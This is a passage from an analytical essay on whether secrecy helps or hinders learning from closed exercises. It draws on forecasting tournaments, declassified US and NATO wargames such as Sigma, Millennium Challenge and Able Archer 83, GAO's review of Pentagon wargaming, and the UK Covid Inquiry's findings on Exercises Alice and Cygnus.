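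Goldstein's comparison doesn't support that claim. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so the comparison can't show how well superforecasters would have done alone. The method also had a great deal of statistical help, while the analysts had only their market. An algorithm weighted people's latest forecasts by their track record, expertise and psychological profile, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. It did this because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is rightly cautious, so a simple average isn't extreme enough.

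For a fairer comparison, Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) looked at a prediction market that the Good Judgment Project had also run for some of its public forecasters. That market did about as well as the classified one. Their later article for the Institute for Progress, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), put the public market's advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant. On these figures, about 70% of the gap disappears when both sides use the same kind of method. A plain average of the public forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

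Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer some evidence on the other side. The following year, superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. If that market had existed a year earlier, it might also have beaten the classified market, which would mean that choosing good forecasters matters as much as the algorithm. This argument combines results from different years and questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, whose employer sells superforecasts, concede that nobody has directly comparable data.

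The choice of questions probably explains much less. Both sides answered the same 139 questions, so neither had an easier set. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know which of the Good Judgment Project's 161 questions that year were among the 139. But for the other 22 to have cancelled the gap, the public forecasters would have had to score about 0.5 worse than the analysts on each of them. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.5, so the public would have needed to do worse than that even if the analysts had been perfect. Goldstein's team did pick the best public method after seeing the results, but several others came within two percentage points of it.

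A subtler problem is that analysts chose which questions to answer. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's post, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting, wondered whether an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. On the other hand, the analysts in the market may have been unusually good. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that they were a small group of volunteers, and that people who like making numerical forecasts may be better at it.

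Secrecy may also have weakened the analysts' method. Markets work best with many traders, and a classified market can admit only people with clearance. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters, the choice between two market designs seemed to matter most when few people were trading. A public project can recruit thousands of people and try twenty ways of combining their answers. This is part of the advantage of being open, so the difference in method is at least partly a real difference between insiders and outsiders.

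Overall, the analysts' secret information gave them no visible advantage over people who read the news. This weakens the argument for closed exercises when it rests mainly on participants knowing more. The Russian invasion of Ukraine was an exception. In early December 2021, US intelligence was already calling the risk of an invasion notable, and later called it very high. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. Secret information presumably helps most when the answer depends on what one government has decided to do.

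The story of the 30% figure is a small case of open scrutiny. Leech and Yagudin at first repeated the error that Goldstein had tested superforecasters. Tim Oliver, a reader who knew the project's public data, objected repeatedly in the comments. Leech and Yagudin then wrote to Good Judgment, which confirmed that Oliver was right, and corrected the post about a week after publishing it. Good Judgment also tidied up its own website. But the public claim was more than eight years old by then, so publication only helps once someone checks. The full comparison still depends on a classified record that people like Oliver can't see.

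### Accurate and ignored

The classified market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports, according to Samotin and colleagues, although Mandel thinks it is too soon to say. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, which suggests that secrecy alone does not make people trust information.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such crowd forecasting projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. Crowd forecasts can threaten the standing of senior specialists, and no agency wanted to run the market. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were came up in 48%. The interviewees all had some knowledge of these projects, so they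 may not be typical. Still, their answers suggest that the lessons of a closed exercise can go unused even among people cleared to read them.

### From short forecasts to AI crises

None of these researchers tested a crisis exercise. The forecasters answered questions such as whether an event would happen by a certain date, and within months they knew who had been right. An exercise mostly produces findings that can't be graded with a Brier score, such as that the ministry has no night-time number for the AI company. The tournaments also didn't isolate the effect of scrutiny, because the groups they compared differed in members, methods and information.

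*Long range subjective probability* examines geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Whether a clever generalist can replace a specialist seems to depend on the subject.

A more direct test for AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical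 Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

So a varied group that is strongly encouraged to argue can still share a blind spot, and the outsiders in the reviewer model need to include people who understand the technology. Track records give a sponsor little help in choosing those people or deciding whose view of an AI catastrophe to trust, because forecasters' accuracy on the short questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks.

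A sponsor might ask an AI for an outside opinion to avoid letting anyone in. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, although it last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Finding the flaw in a briefing pack is a different task, and twenty copies of one model are hardly independent reviewers. If the designers used the same model to write the pack, it might well overlook the same flaw when reviewing it.

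## Declassified defence wargames

Unlike the participants in those experiments, some players in secret military exercises were about to start a war, or worked for people who were. Governments have since released enough of the records for outsiders to compare what the players concluded with what happened next. Five exercises by the United States and NATO are especially well known.

### Sigma and the bombing of North Vietnam

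From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of secret games, called Sigma, about how a war in Vietnam might go. Sigma I-64, in April 1964, had three teams of about 15 players each, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. The game used free adjudication, in which referees rely on their judgement instead of fixed rules.

Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was there, described the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The players were testing whether American air strikes on North Vietnam could keep the South from collapsing, and some of the American team firmly believed in victory through airpower. The American team bombed North Vietnam, which took heavy damage but carried on. By the end, the Americans could either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force,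 came to critique the game on its last day and furiously accused the organisers of rigging it.

More senior officials played a second version that September, with General Earle Wheeler leading the North Vietnamese side. Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Hanoi responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever. The real bombing campaign began a few months later.

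Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the games in the series had much the same outcome even though the players, scenarios and rules changed. As early as 1962, the communist team said it meant to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose. The organisers also warned that the government would need strong support from Congress and the public.

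A finding that recurs with different players is much better evidence than a single game, but these players all came from the same government. LeMay's complaint also had some basis, because under free adjudication the damage a bombing raid does to the enemy's will depends on what the referees believe about bombing. The war didn't settle the argument, because President Johnson increased the bombing gradually and LeMay had wanted a much heavier campaign.

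According to Schneider and Ganz, cabinet members received the reports, and officials cited the games in discussions at the State Department and the National Security Council. But they found no archival evidence that the results went beyond Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to President Johnson. Kempster's account conflicts with this, though neither is conclusive. His source, Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who had led a related study of the bombing plan, guessed that the president had "probably" read the results.

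It may not matter much which is right, because President Johnson heard something close to the main finding. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had lost confidence in the bombing plan partly because of the games. In April 1965 he sent Johnson a memo arguing that modest attacks on the North wouldn't make Hanoi give in. McCone wanted to hit the North suddenly and hard, so even people who accepted the finding disagreed about what to do.

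There is fairly strong evidence for the rival explanation of Sigma's lack of influence, that senior officials knew the results and rejected them. McNamara thought the games put too much weight on human emotion and too little on rational calculation of damage. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, took part and was also dismissive. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, asked his boss, Dean Rusk, why they were considering air strikes when a recent game had shown that such strikes wouldn't work. When Ball later set out his doubts in a 67-page paper, Rusk and Bundy rejected it, according to the recollection that Ford cites.

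Robert Johnson's explanation is that the critics had nothing better to offer. His committee doubted that bombing would work but couldn't suggest another way to prevent a communist victory, and the government wasn't willing to accept such a victory through negotiation. Ford adds that intelligence officers were thinking mainly about Vietnam, and policymakers about America's position in the world. Written intelligence estimates with similar warnings had just as little effect, so the problem wasn't limited to wargames.

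Some of the games also came too late. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* covers a game played from 26 to 30 July 1965. President Johnson announced a large increase in American troops on 28 July, halfway through the game.

Secrecy therefore kept the findings from Congress but did little to keep them from the people who made the decisions. In August 1964 Congress authorised the president to use force in Vietnam, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Few of those members, if any, can have known that officials had simulated the war that April and reached a stalemate. A senator with the report could at least have made McNamara explain in public why he thought it was wrong. That might not have changed the policy, since Schneider and Ganz point out that public wargames about Taiwan haven't influenced the Pentagon much either.

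### Desert Crossing

McNamara knew what he was rejecting. General Anthony Zinni came to believe that his successors had never even heard of his exercise on Iraq.

In 1999 General Anthony Zinni led US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. He had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none for rebuilding Iraq afterwards. From 28 to 30 June, the command gathered more than 70 people from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies to discuss a draft plan called Desert Crossing. The event was a seminar, which makes it closer to a tabletop exercise, though people usually call it a wargame.

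The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes government records, posted the after-action report in 2006. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarises it. Participants expected rival groups to compete for power and hostile neighbours to get involved, and they thought the country might split along religious and ethnic lines. Some expected widespread bloodshed under a transitional government. The participants didn't think democracy was feasible, and they warned that restoring order might not be enough if the new government looked weak or subservient to foreigners. Much of this happened after the United States invaded in 2003.

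Zinni retired in 2000. As the invasion approached, he phoned his old headquarters and told the staff to look at Desert Crossing again. According to his 2004 account, they replied, "What's that? Never heard of it." He concluded that the military had forgotten the exercise within a few years.

But some of the earlier thinking seems to have survived, even if the name didn't. Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, and the first version drawn up by his successor, Tommy Franks, called for 385,000. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, then insisted on far fewer. Victor Renuart, an Air Force general, has said that planners considered the exercise's conclusions but rejected them because they implied three armoured divisions, and Central Command wanted only one, supported by light infantry. Renuart's and Zinni's accounts could both be true, since the person who answered Zinni's call may not have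 been the one who rejected his plan. Zinni also heard that the Pentagon had taken over the planning, which would have left his old staff little reason to look for the file.

Other agencies lost interest while the exercise was still fresh in memory. Zinni says that when he asked the State Department, the Department of Commerce and others afterwards to take on parts of a reconstruction plan, they refused even to look at it. The State Department had sent people to the seminar, so the secrecy of the findings can't explain its refusal.

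Secrecy probably did more damage to the public debate. In October 2002 Zinni warned in a speech that a transition in Iraq wouldn't be easy. The conclusions of 70 officials supported him, but their report was still classified, so people could take his warning as the opinion of one retired general who was against the war.

Central Command declassified the report in 2004, but that didn't automatically bring it back to the command's attention. When the Archive posted it two years later, a spokeswoman declined to comment because she wasn't familiar with the documents, according to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*. The Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, told the press that the exercise suggested Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops. A three-day seminar is weak support for that claim, because the participants could identify likely problems but had no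 way of finding out how many soldiers it would take to solve them.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 went wrong during play. US Joint Forces Command, which developed new methods of fighting for the whole military, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some at computers and some in the field. Congress had ordered the exercise, and the command used it to test "rapid decisive operations", a theory that better information and technology would let American forces win very quickly.

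In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructed the game from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials. The American team had 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led an opposing team of 90, which played a country much like Iran or Iraq. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised "free play" and said that Van Riper's side could win.

Van Riper's side nearly won at once. The Americans sent an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Within about ten minutes, 19 American ships had sunk, including the aircraft carrier. Kernan then told the referees to refloat the ships.

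He had a practical reason. Real paratroopers and marines were available for only 36 hours to rehearse an invasion, which they couldn't do without a fleet. Zenko thinks anyone running such a complicated event would have done the same, and restarting a game is harmless as long as the organisers keep the first result.

The bigger problem was what the referees did after the restart. Van Riper recorded it in a secret report, which the Pentagon has since released in part as the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002):

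- Under one version of the night-time rules, American ground forces could start a fight and Van Riper's couldn't.
- The exercise director went over Van Riper's head and gave orders to his chief of staff. Air-defence crews had to switch on their radars so that the Americans could find and destroy them, and the referees planned to turn off any that survived.
- The American team couldn't muster enough troops to attack four islands, so the referees wrote in a surrender on two of them.
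- The Americans couldn't find the enemy commander. The referees supplied his location each day from 5 August until 9 August, when he died as planned.
- American ships fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than they could have had, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

Van Riper had doubted the new theory from the start, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but his report seems fairly careful. He graded each problem by how much it mattered and thought, for example, that the biased news coverage inside the game would make only a minor difference. He also recorded a correction in the Americans' favour. A software fault had prevented some American missiles from shooting down his air-launched ones, and when an expert removed the hits scored by those air-launched missiles, the Americans lost one fewer ship.

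Van Riper had been through something similar the year before. In the exercise Unified Vision 2001, the referees told him that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander never knew where the missiles were. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. Van Riper disagreed, but members of Congress had only the command's account of the exercise.

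In 2002 Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and got no response. He also e-mailed his concerns to several colleagues, and one of the e-mails reached the *Army Times*, which published the story in August. Officials denied the allegations, and General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he absolutely believed that nobody had rigged the game. Kernan briefed reporters again on 17 September, in a session published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). By October, the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) was discussing whether the organisers had scripted an American victory. It compared the exercise to the Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway, in which the umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending their superiors.

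In the 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, staff of the U.S. Joint Forces Command conceded that "the end state was scripted" to ensure an American victory. The public couldn't read that for most of a decade. The report's summary is much more positive and calls the exercise a "major milestone".

Van Riper's report took even longer to come out. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, learned of it from the *Army Times* article and requested it in 2013. The Pentagon released a redacted copy in 2024, after five agencies had reviewed it (National Security Archive, *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare*, 2024). Van Riper told Jones that the government could have released the report with the same redactions the day after he wrote it (*How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*).

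He is probably right about most of it. Some of the report concerns real weapons and how to beat them, and a government has good reason to hide that from Iran. But it is hard to see how Iran could have used the news that the referees had arranged a surrender on two imaginary islands. The leak revealed the more sensitive information, that cheap missiles and speedboats might overwhelm a carrier group, while the detailed evidence of scripting stayed secret for years.

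Even so, the leak had some useful effects. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) say in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered, and that teachers have used the game for over a decade as an example of what not to do. Anderson had played on Van Riper's team. The losing commander, B. B. Bell, learned from the sinking of his fleet without needing a leak. He became an enthusiast for red teams, which attack a plan from an enemy's point of view, and estimates that he set up at least 20. Zenko concludes that the exercise was highly useful, though Rumsfeld and other senior officials didn't take in the bad news.

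### Proud Prophet

Most people who write about Sigma or Desert Crossing complain that nobody listened. Proud Prophet has a better reputation, as the game that persuaded American leaders to give up their belief in limited nuclear war.

In the summer of 1983, several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies fought an imaginary war between NATO and the Soviet Union, playing round the clock for 12 days. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had proposed the game, led the referees. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, explains that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's top general, John Vessey, made the final decisions themselves but used stand-ins to hide it. Weinberger thought people would play differently if they knew, and that a leak to the press might alarm the Soviet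 Union.

The American side followed NATO's actual doctrine. NATO would first defend itself with conventional weapons. If that failed, it would use a few nuclear weapons to make the enemy reconsider, and as a last resort it would launch an all-out attack. The Soviet side instead replied with its own nuclear weapons, and both sides moved on to larger ones. They explained themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger eventually ordered the all-out attack, and the game ended with half a billion people dead.

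Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, has written that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out several strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons. The main evidence that the game changed anyone's mind is his account and that of Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Both men were well placed to know, but they also had a strong motive to believe that their game had mattered.

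The released documents neither confirm nor refute them. The Pentagon has declassified the after-action report but blacked out much of it, including the findings and their real-world implications. War Room quotes a passage in which the staff who wrote the report observed that a signal that seems simple and clear to one side can be hard for the other to understand. That is a good reason to worry about limited nuclear war, but it isn't evidence of what Weinberger believed before or after the game.

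The larger claim, that Proud Prophet ended belief in limited nuclear war, looks doubtful given what the government and its allies did next. NATO staff rehearsed a limited nuclear strike in the exercise Able Archer in November 1983, a few months after Proud Prophet, and until 1991 NATO kept the doctrine that the American side had followed. Weinberger may well have privately lost faith in such strikes years before alliance doctrine changed, but that is a much weaker claim, and the released text can't support the larger one.

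The game also can't show how the Soviet Union would have behaved. War Room concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, since the Soviet team kept fighting when they expected it to stop. But the Soviet team was made up of Americans, who used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game therefore exposed a useful disagreement among Americans, but it couldn't show who was right.

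Secrecy almost certainly made Proud Prophet a better game. Few officials would have brought real nuclear war plans to an open exercise, and Weinberger might not have taken part at all. But more than forty years later, outsiders still cannot verify the game's influence.

### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer every year to practise the procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November and involved headquarters staff, not troops. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) contains a summary by a NATO historian and the first declassified after-action reports. In the scenario, "Orange", a thinly disguised Soviet bloc, had already invaded and was using chemical weapons. NATO's commander got permission to fire nuclear weapons at fixed targets in Orange's satellite states. Orange kept advancing, so NATO struck again on the last morning, and the exercise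 then ended as scheduled. The exercise was meant to test procedures, so its outcome does not show whether such strikes would work.

Historians still argue about whether Able Archer 83 frightened the Soviet Union into preparing for a real nuclear attack. Jones shows that the exercise was less routine than doubters often suggest. Staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one. Just beforehand, in a related exercise, 170 flights had carried American troops to Europe under radio silence. Some of this matched the signs that Soviet intelligence officers had orders to watch for. Participants also kept calling B-52 flights "strikes", and Air Force staff worried in an after-action report about how an eavesdropper would interpret that.

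There is also some evidence that the Soviets reacted. In May 1984, American intelligence agencies reported that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on high alert during the exercise and readied nuclear strike forces. But when NATO's historian interviewed several senior participants in 2006, none remembered a war scare or even an unusual Soviet response. Sir Peter Terry, who had played NATO's commander, said categorically that there had been no scare.

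Terry's recollection is weaker evidence than it sounds. Jones reports that the United States removed references to the Soviet alert from the intelligence it shared with its NATO allies, so a British officer like Terry could have run the whole exercise without hearing about it. But the alert doesn't prove that Soviet leaders expected an attack. It might have been a precaution or a show, and President Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were just "huffing and puffing". Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later the Soviet chief of staff, told an interviewer that he didn't remember Able Archer. He considered the much larger troop movements before it the most dangerous exercises.

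If there was a scare, publishing the scenario might not have prevented it. Soviet analysts already knew that NATO held exercises every autumn, and an American general said openly that the Eastern bloc watched them very carefully. The analysts feared that one of these exercises might be cover for an attack, and a government planning such an attack would also publish a reassuring scenario.

Secrecy has made the episode harder to settle. NATO's summary is six pages long, and the record behind it was still classified when Jones wrote. Most of the messages and simulated incidents were never archived, and the most useful missing evidence is probably in Moscow anyway.

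### Which games become famous

These five cases are probably not typical. A secret game becomes known only if someone keeps the papers, someone outside learns that they exist and asks for them, and an official agrees to release them. Jones could ask for Van Riper's report only because an angry general's e-mail had leaked, and a wargame that went fairly well is less likely to prompt such a leak.

People also look for games that later events seem to have confirmed. Sigma is famous because the United States lost in Vietnam, and the press covered Desert Crossing in 2006 because Iraq was falling apart. Millennium Challenge drew attention again in March 2026, when HotAir's *America Lost an Infamous Wargame to Iran. That's Why We're Winning Now* (2026) described arguments about Van Riper spreading across Reddit and X after the United States began an operation against Iran.

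This kind of selection can make games with no predictive value look accurate. Suppose the Pentagon has held 200 secret games about planned policies, and the players predicted failure in a random 20% of them. If half of the policies then fail, the players will have correctly predicted failure in 20 games. In another 20, they will have predicted failures that never happened, and 80 policies will have failed without any warning. A historian who looks for ignored warnings will find 20 of them, and could use them to argue persuasively that the games predict failure.

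This objection is weaker against Sigma than against the other games, because Sigma's players reached similar results several times and gave reasons that people can still examine. Desert Crossing was a single event, and its participants listed so many things that might go wrong that some were bound to happen.

Selection also distorts how influential wargames appear, probably in the opposite direction. If a game persuades a government to drop a bad plan, there is no disaster to compare it with, and journalists have no reason to request the file thirty years later. The famous cases will therefore include too many games that governments ignored. They can show that officials sometimes reject a sound warning, or that referees sometimes script a result, but not how often either happens.

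To estimate that, researchers would need a list of all the games held over some period, perhaps from the Pentagon's repository of wargame reports. They would have to choose a random sample before finding out how events turned out, and then read the reports, including a great many about wars that never happened.

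## Audits and public inquiries into closed exercises

The Pentagon couldn't give researchers that list because it doesn't keep a complete one. GAO discovered this while reviewing the department's wargaming for the House Armed Services Committee. The committee had asked about wargames in general rather than one that had gone wrong, so the review is a useful check on the famous cases.

Between August 2021 and April 2023, GAO's auditors gathered information from more than 50 organisations, watched two wargames, and attended a wargaming course and a conference. They also asked 42 defence organisations about their games in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Thirty-five reported costs, totalling at least $279 million. The true total is probably higher, since nobody in the department has to track what a wargame costs.

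GAO drew up 13 principles for a good wargame from the ten sets of guidance that Pentagon officials said they used. One analyst looked for recurring points and a second checked the results. The principles cover how to design, run, document and analyse a game. Officials generally agreed with them, so the department seems to know what a good wargame looks like. But GAO didn't grade games against the principles, so its review can't show how many games were good.

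Officials were fairly open with the auditors about bias. Staff at one military command said a game run by an aerospace contractor had made them wonder whether the contractor was using it to promote its own equipment. GAO published this without naming the command or the company, which is a small piece of evidence that people will admit awkward things for a public report if they are not identified.

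### The Pentagon's library of wargames

In 2015 a Defense Department review found that wargame results reached neither the rest of the department nor its senior leaders. The department responded by setting up the Wargaming Repository, a digital library on its secret network. Garrett Heath and Oleg Svet, whose office managed the library, reported in a Modern War Institute article on its first few years that it had more than 750 entries for finished and planned games. Over 800 officials had viewed the entries more than 14,000 times, and 73% of the views came from organisations that hadn't run the game they were viewing.

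The figure suggests a lot of interest in other organisations' wargames, but it counts views, and a few analysts could account for most of them. Wong and Heath (2021), in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, say that three-quarters of *users* looked at other organisations' games. The difference may come from newer data or from loose wording.

The library had summaries of more than 600 games but full reports on only a little over 100. Wong and Heath add that basic information about a game's design, scenario and lessons was often missing. An analyst with the right clearance could therefore read a game's conclusion but have no way to check it.

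By 2023 the library had bigger problems. Most organisations didn't have to upload anything, and some chose not to because the site was hard to navigate and few others were contributing. It only accepted material up to the "secret" level, which excluded the most highly classified games. Several wargaming officials told GAO they had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. The Army, the Navy and the agency that runs American spy satellites had their own systems and no routine way of sharing their contents. General Zinni's old headquarters may have lost track of Desert Crossing in a similar way.

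Most of the people who couldn't find the reports were allowed to read them, so keeping the games from the public didn't directly cause any of this. But secrecy makes reports easier to forget. Libraries and search engines keep a published report findable without the sponsor's help, while a classified one stays findable only if somebody maintains a system for it.

Results may reach senior leaders more reliably than they reach colleagues in other offices. The Pentagon has a fund of $10 million a year for games on its leaders' priorities, and Heath and Svet report that senior leaders received briefings on 52 of the first 54. Their one public example of a game's influence is from April 2018, when the head of US Transportation Command told Congress that a game had revealed serious security weaknesses and changed how the command planned for losses and cyberattacks. He was describing his own command's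 game, and members of Congress had little to check his account against. Eric Heginbotham, a researcher at MIT, made a similar complaint in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, saying that if the public is going to hear tidbits from games, it would be good to have some explanation of the games themselves.

GAO made ten recommendations in 2023, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. According to GAO's online progress list, the department has carried out three. The Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force have each set standards for training or qualifying their wargamers. The other seven remain open, including all three about sharing: a common approach to wargame data, a master calendar, and a rule that organisations must report the games they are planning. The Pentagon paid for a study of the data problem, but as of December 2025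 it hadn't told GAO what came of the study. The list is public, so publicity evidently doesn't guarantee action, even on recommendations the department has accepted.

### Better information or better checking

Some officers think the Pentagon isn't secretive enough about its war games. In 2022 Gabe Arrington, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, argued in Defense One's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* that too many games use outdated, vague or wrong data, and that games about long-term strategy are too often unclassified. Senior leaders rely on secret intelligence for real decisions, so he thinks a game that leaves it out is a poor guide.

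Arrington doesn't say how many games were bad, but one official told GAO about a somewhat similar case. A research centre was running a game without knowing about certain underwater capabilities, so it couldn't properly judge what the players' moves would achieve. GAO treats this as a gap in expertise, which people with the right naval experience could have filled without anyone publishing the game.

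But classification can also keep good data away from the people who design games. Contractors told GAO that sensitive data had reached them late, and that their games about the future suffered because they couldn't get information about decisions the Pentagon hadn't yet made. Arrington complains that the Pentagon has no process for getting new data to every organisation that runs wargames. He proposes a single centre that reports to the country's second most senior military officer. This might well solve the data problem, but one group's mistakes could then turn up in every game.

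An exercise's need for secret data depends on the question it is meant to answer. A game whose outcome depends on the range of a torpedo is probably useless without such data. A game about whether officials know who has the authority to close a port needs very little, and if the organisers classify it anyway, they lose potential critics.

### Exercise Alice

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compare exercises with a real pandemic, whereas GAO had looked mainly at preparations for wars that hadn't happened. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, could compel officials to hand over documents and testify under oath. For the first stage, on preparedness, her team identified more than 18,000 relevant documents and heard from 68 witnesses. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) traces what happened after two exercises, from the day they ended to the arrival of Covid-19.

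In February 2016 British health officials met in London for Exercise Alice, which imagined an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. South Korea had dealt with a real outbreak the year before by quarantining around 17,000 people, and the participants wanted to know more about it. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a test that laboratories could scale up, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

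The Department of Health was required to assign each action to somebody but never did. Its most senior civil servant told the Inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of the actions, but nobody finished the paper on South Korea or the plans for quarantine. In September 2020 the department conceded that a better understanding of how Asian countries responded might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

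Local government had no part in Alice and didn't receive the report. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, didn't learn of the exercise until autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

This is the clearest case of secrecy preventing people from learning a lesson, because the councils' representatives didn't know the report existed and so couldn't ask for it. But Lloyd was speaking with hindsight, and on behalf of councils that would rather not share the blame. Councils also couldn't have built a national quarantine system alone, and the department that could have built one had the report all along.

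### Exercise Cygnus

Eight months after Alice, the government held a much larger exercise, Cygnus. It lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, prisons and local emergency planning groups. The scenario began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers and officials handled it in four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

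The Cygnus report said British plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of its 22 detailed lessons concerned how heavily hospitals would depend on care homes if they moved patients out to free up beds.

Exercise Cygnus also had a serious gap. Its story began in week seven of a flu pandemic, so the players couldn't practise preventing the initial spread, and they didn't consider other diseases. Hallett found that no British exercise before Covid-19 had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. She also found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had looked at Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a new disease capable of causing a pandemic. Officials already had both reports, so openness could have helped only by allowing other people to ask that question.

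It is unclear exactly who outside central government could read the Cygnus report. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the groups in which councils and emergency services plan together, took part. But the distribution list included all 42, and the report was meant to go on a website for emergency planners, so some council staff may well have seen it. The Local Government Association got a copy only in 2020, after another organisation took legal action. Private care-home companies and the Royal College of Nursing couldn't learn from the report either. This mattered for the care homes because of what the exercise had revealed about the demands hospitals would make of them.

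### Lessons that officials had and didn't use

People in government knew the lessons in detail. An official paper marked "Official: Sensitive", released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), lists the work meant to address each of the 22. In June 2020, well into the pandemic, 14 were still incomplete.

In February 2017 Theresa May, the prime minister, and other ministers discussed pandemic flu in a sub-committee of the National Security Council. They agreed that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of controlling the spread. Officials then set up a board to do the work, but its plan left out all three. The record of the ministers' meeting doesn't mention Cygnus's main conclusion.

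That sub-committee never met again, and the board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had heard about Cygnus and the board and found it "reassuring" that a structure existed to deal with the problem.

| Lesson or decision | Who outside didn't have it | What became of it by early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from South Korea's response to MERS (Alice) | The Local Government Association | Nobody finished the briefing paper |
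| Compare quarantine with self-isolation (Alice) | The Local Government Association | The department put its quarantine work on hold |
| Prepare social care for extra demand (Cygnus) | Private care-home companies | Plans were unfinished |
| Consider keeping non-essential workers at home (ministers, 2017) | The public | Officials left it out of the work plan |

In each row, somebody in central government knew what needed doing. Secrecy stopped outsiders from preparing or complaining, but it doesn't explain why insiders did so little. Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the EU without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Hallett accepts that it caused delays but thinks the pandemic work would have been late anyway. An official had already warned in August 2017 that the health department wasn't putting enough resources into that work.

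### Would publication have helped?

Hallett lists lack of openness last among the causes of inaction, and calls it only a "possible" one. She says wider publication "may have triggered comment and response from others". An inquiry with her powers can establish who received a report and what they did with it, but not what would have happened if the report had been made public in 2017.

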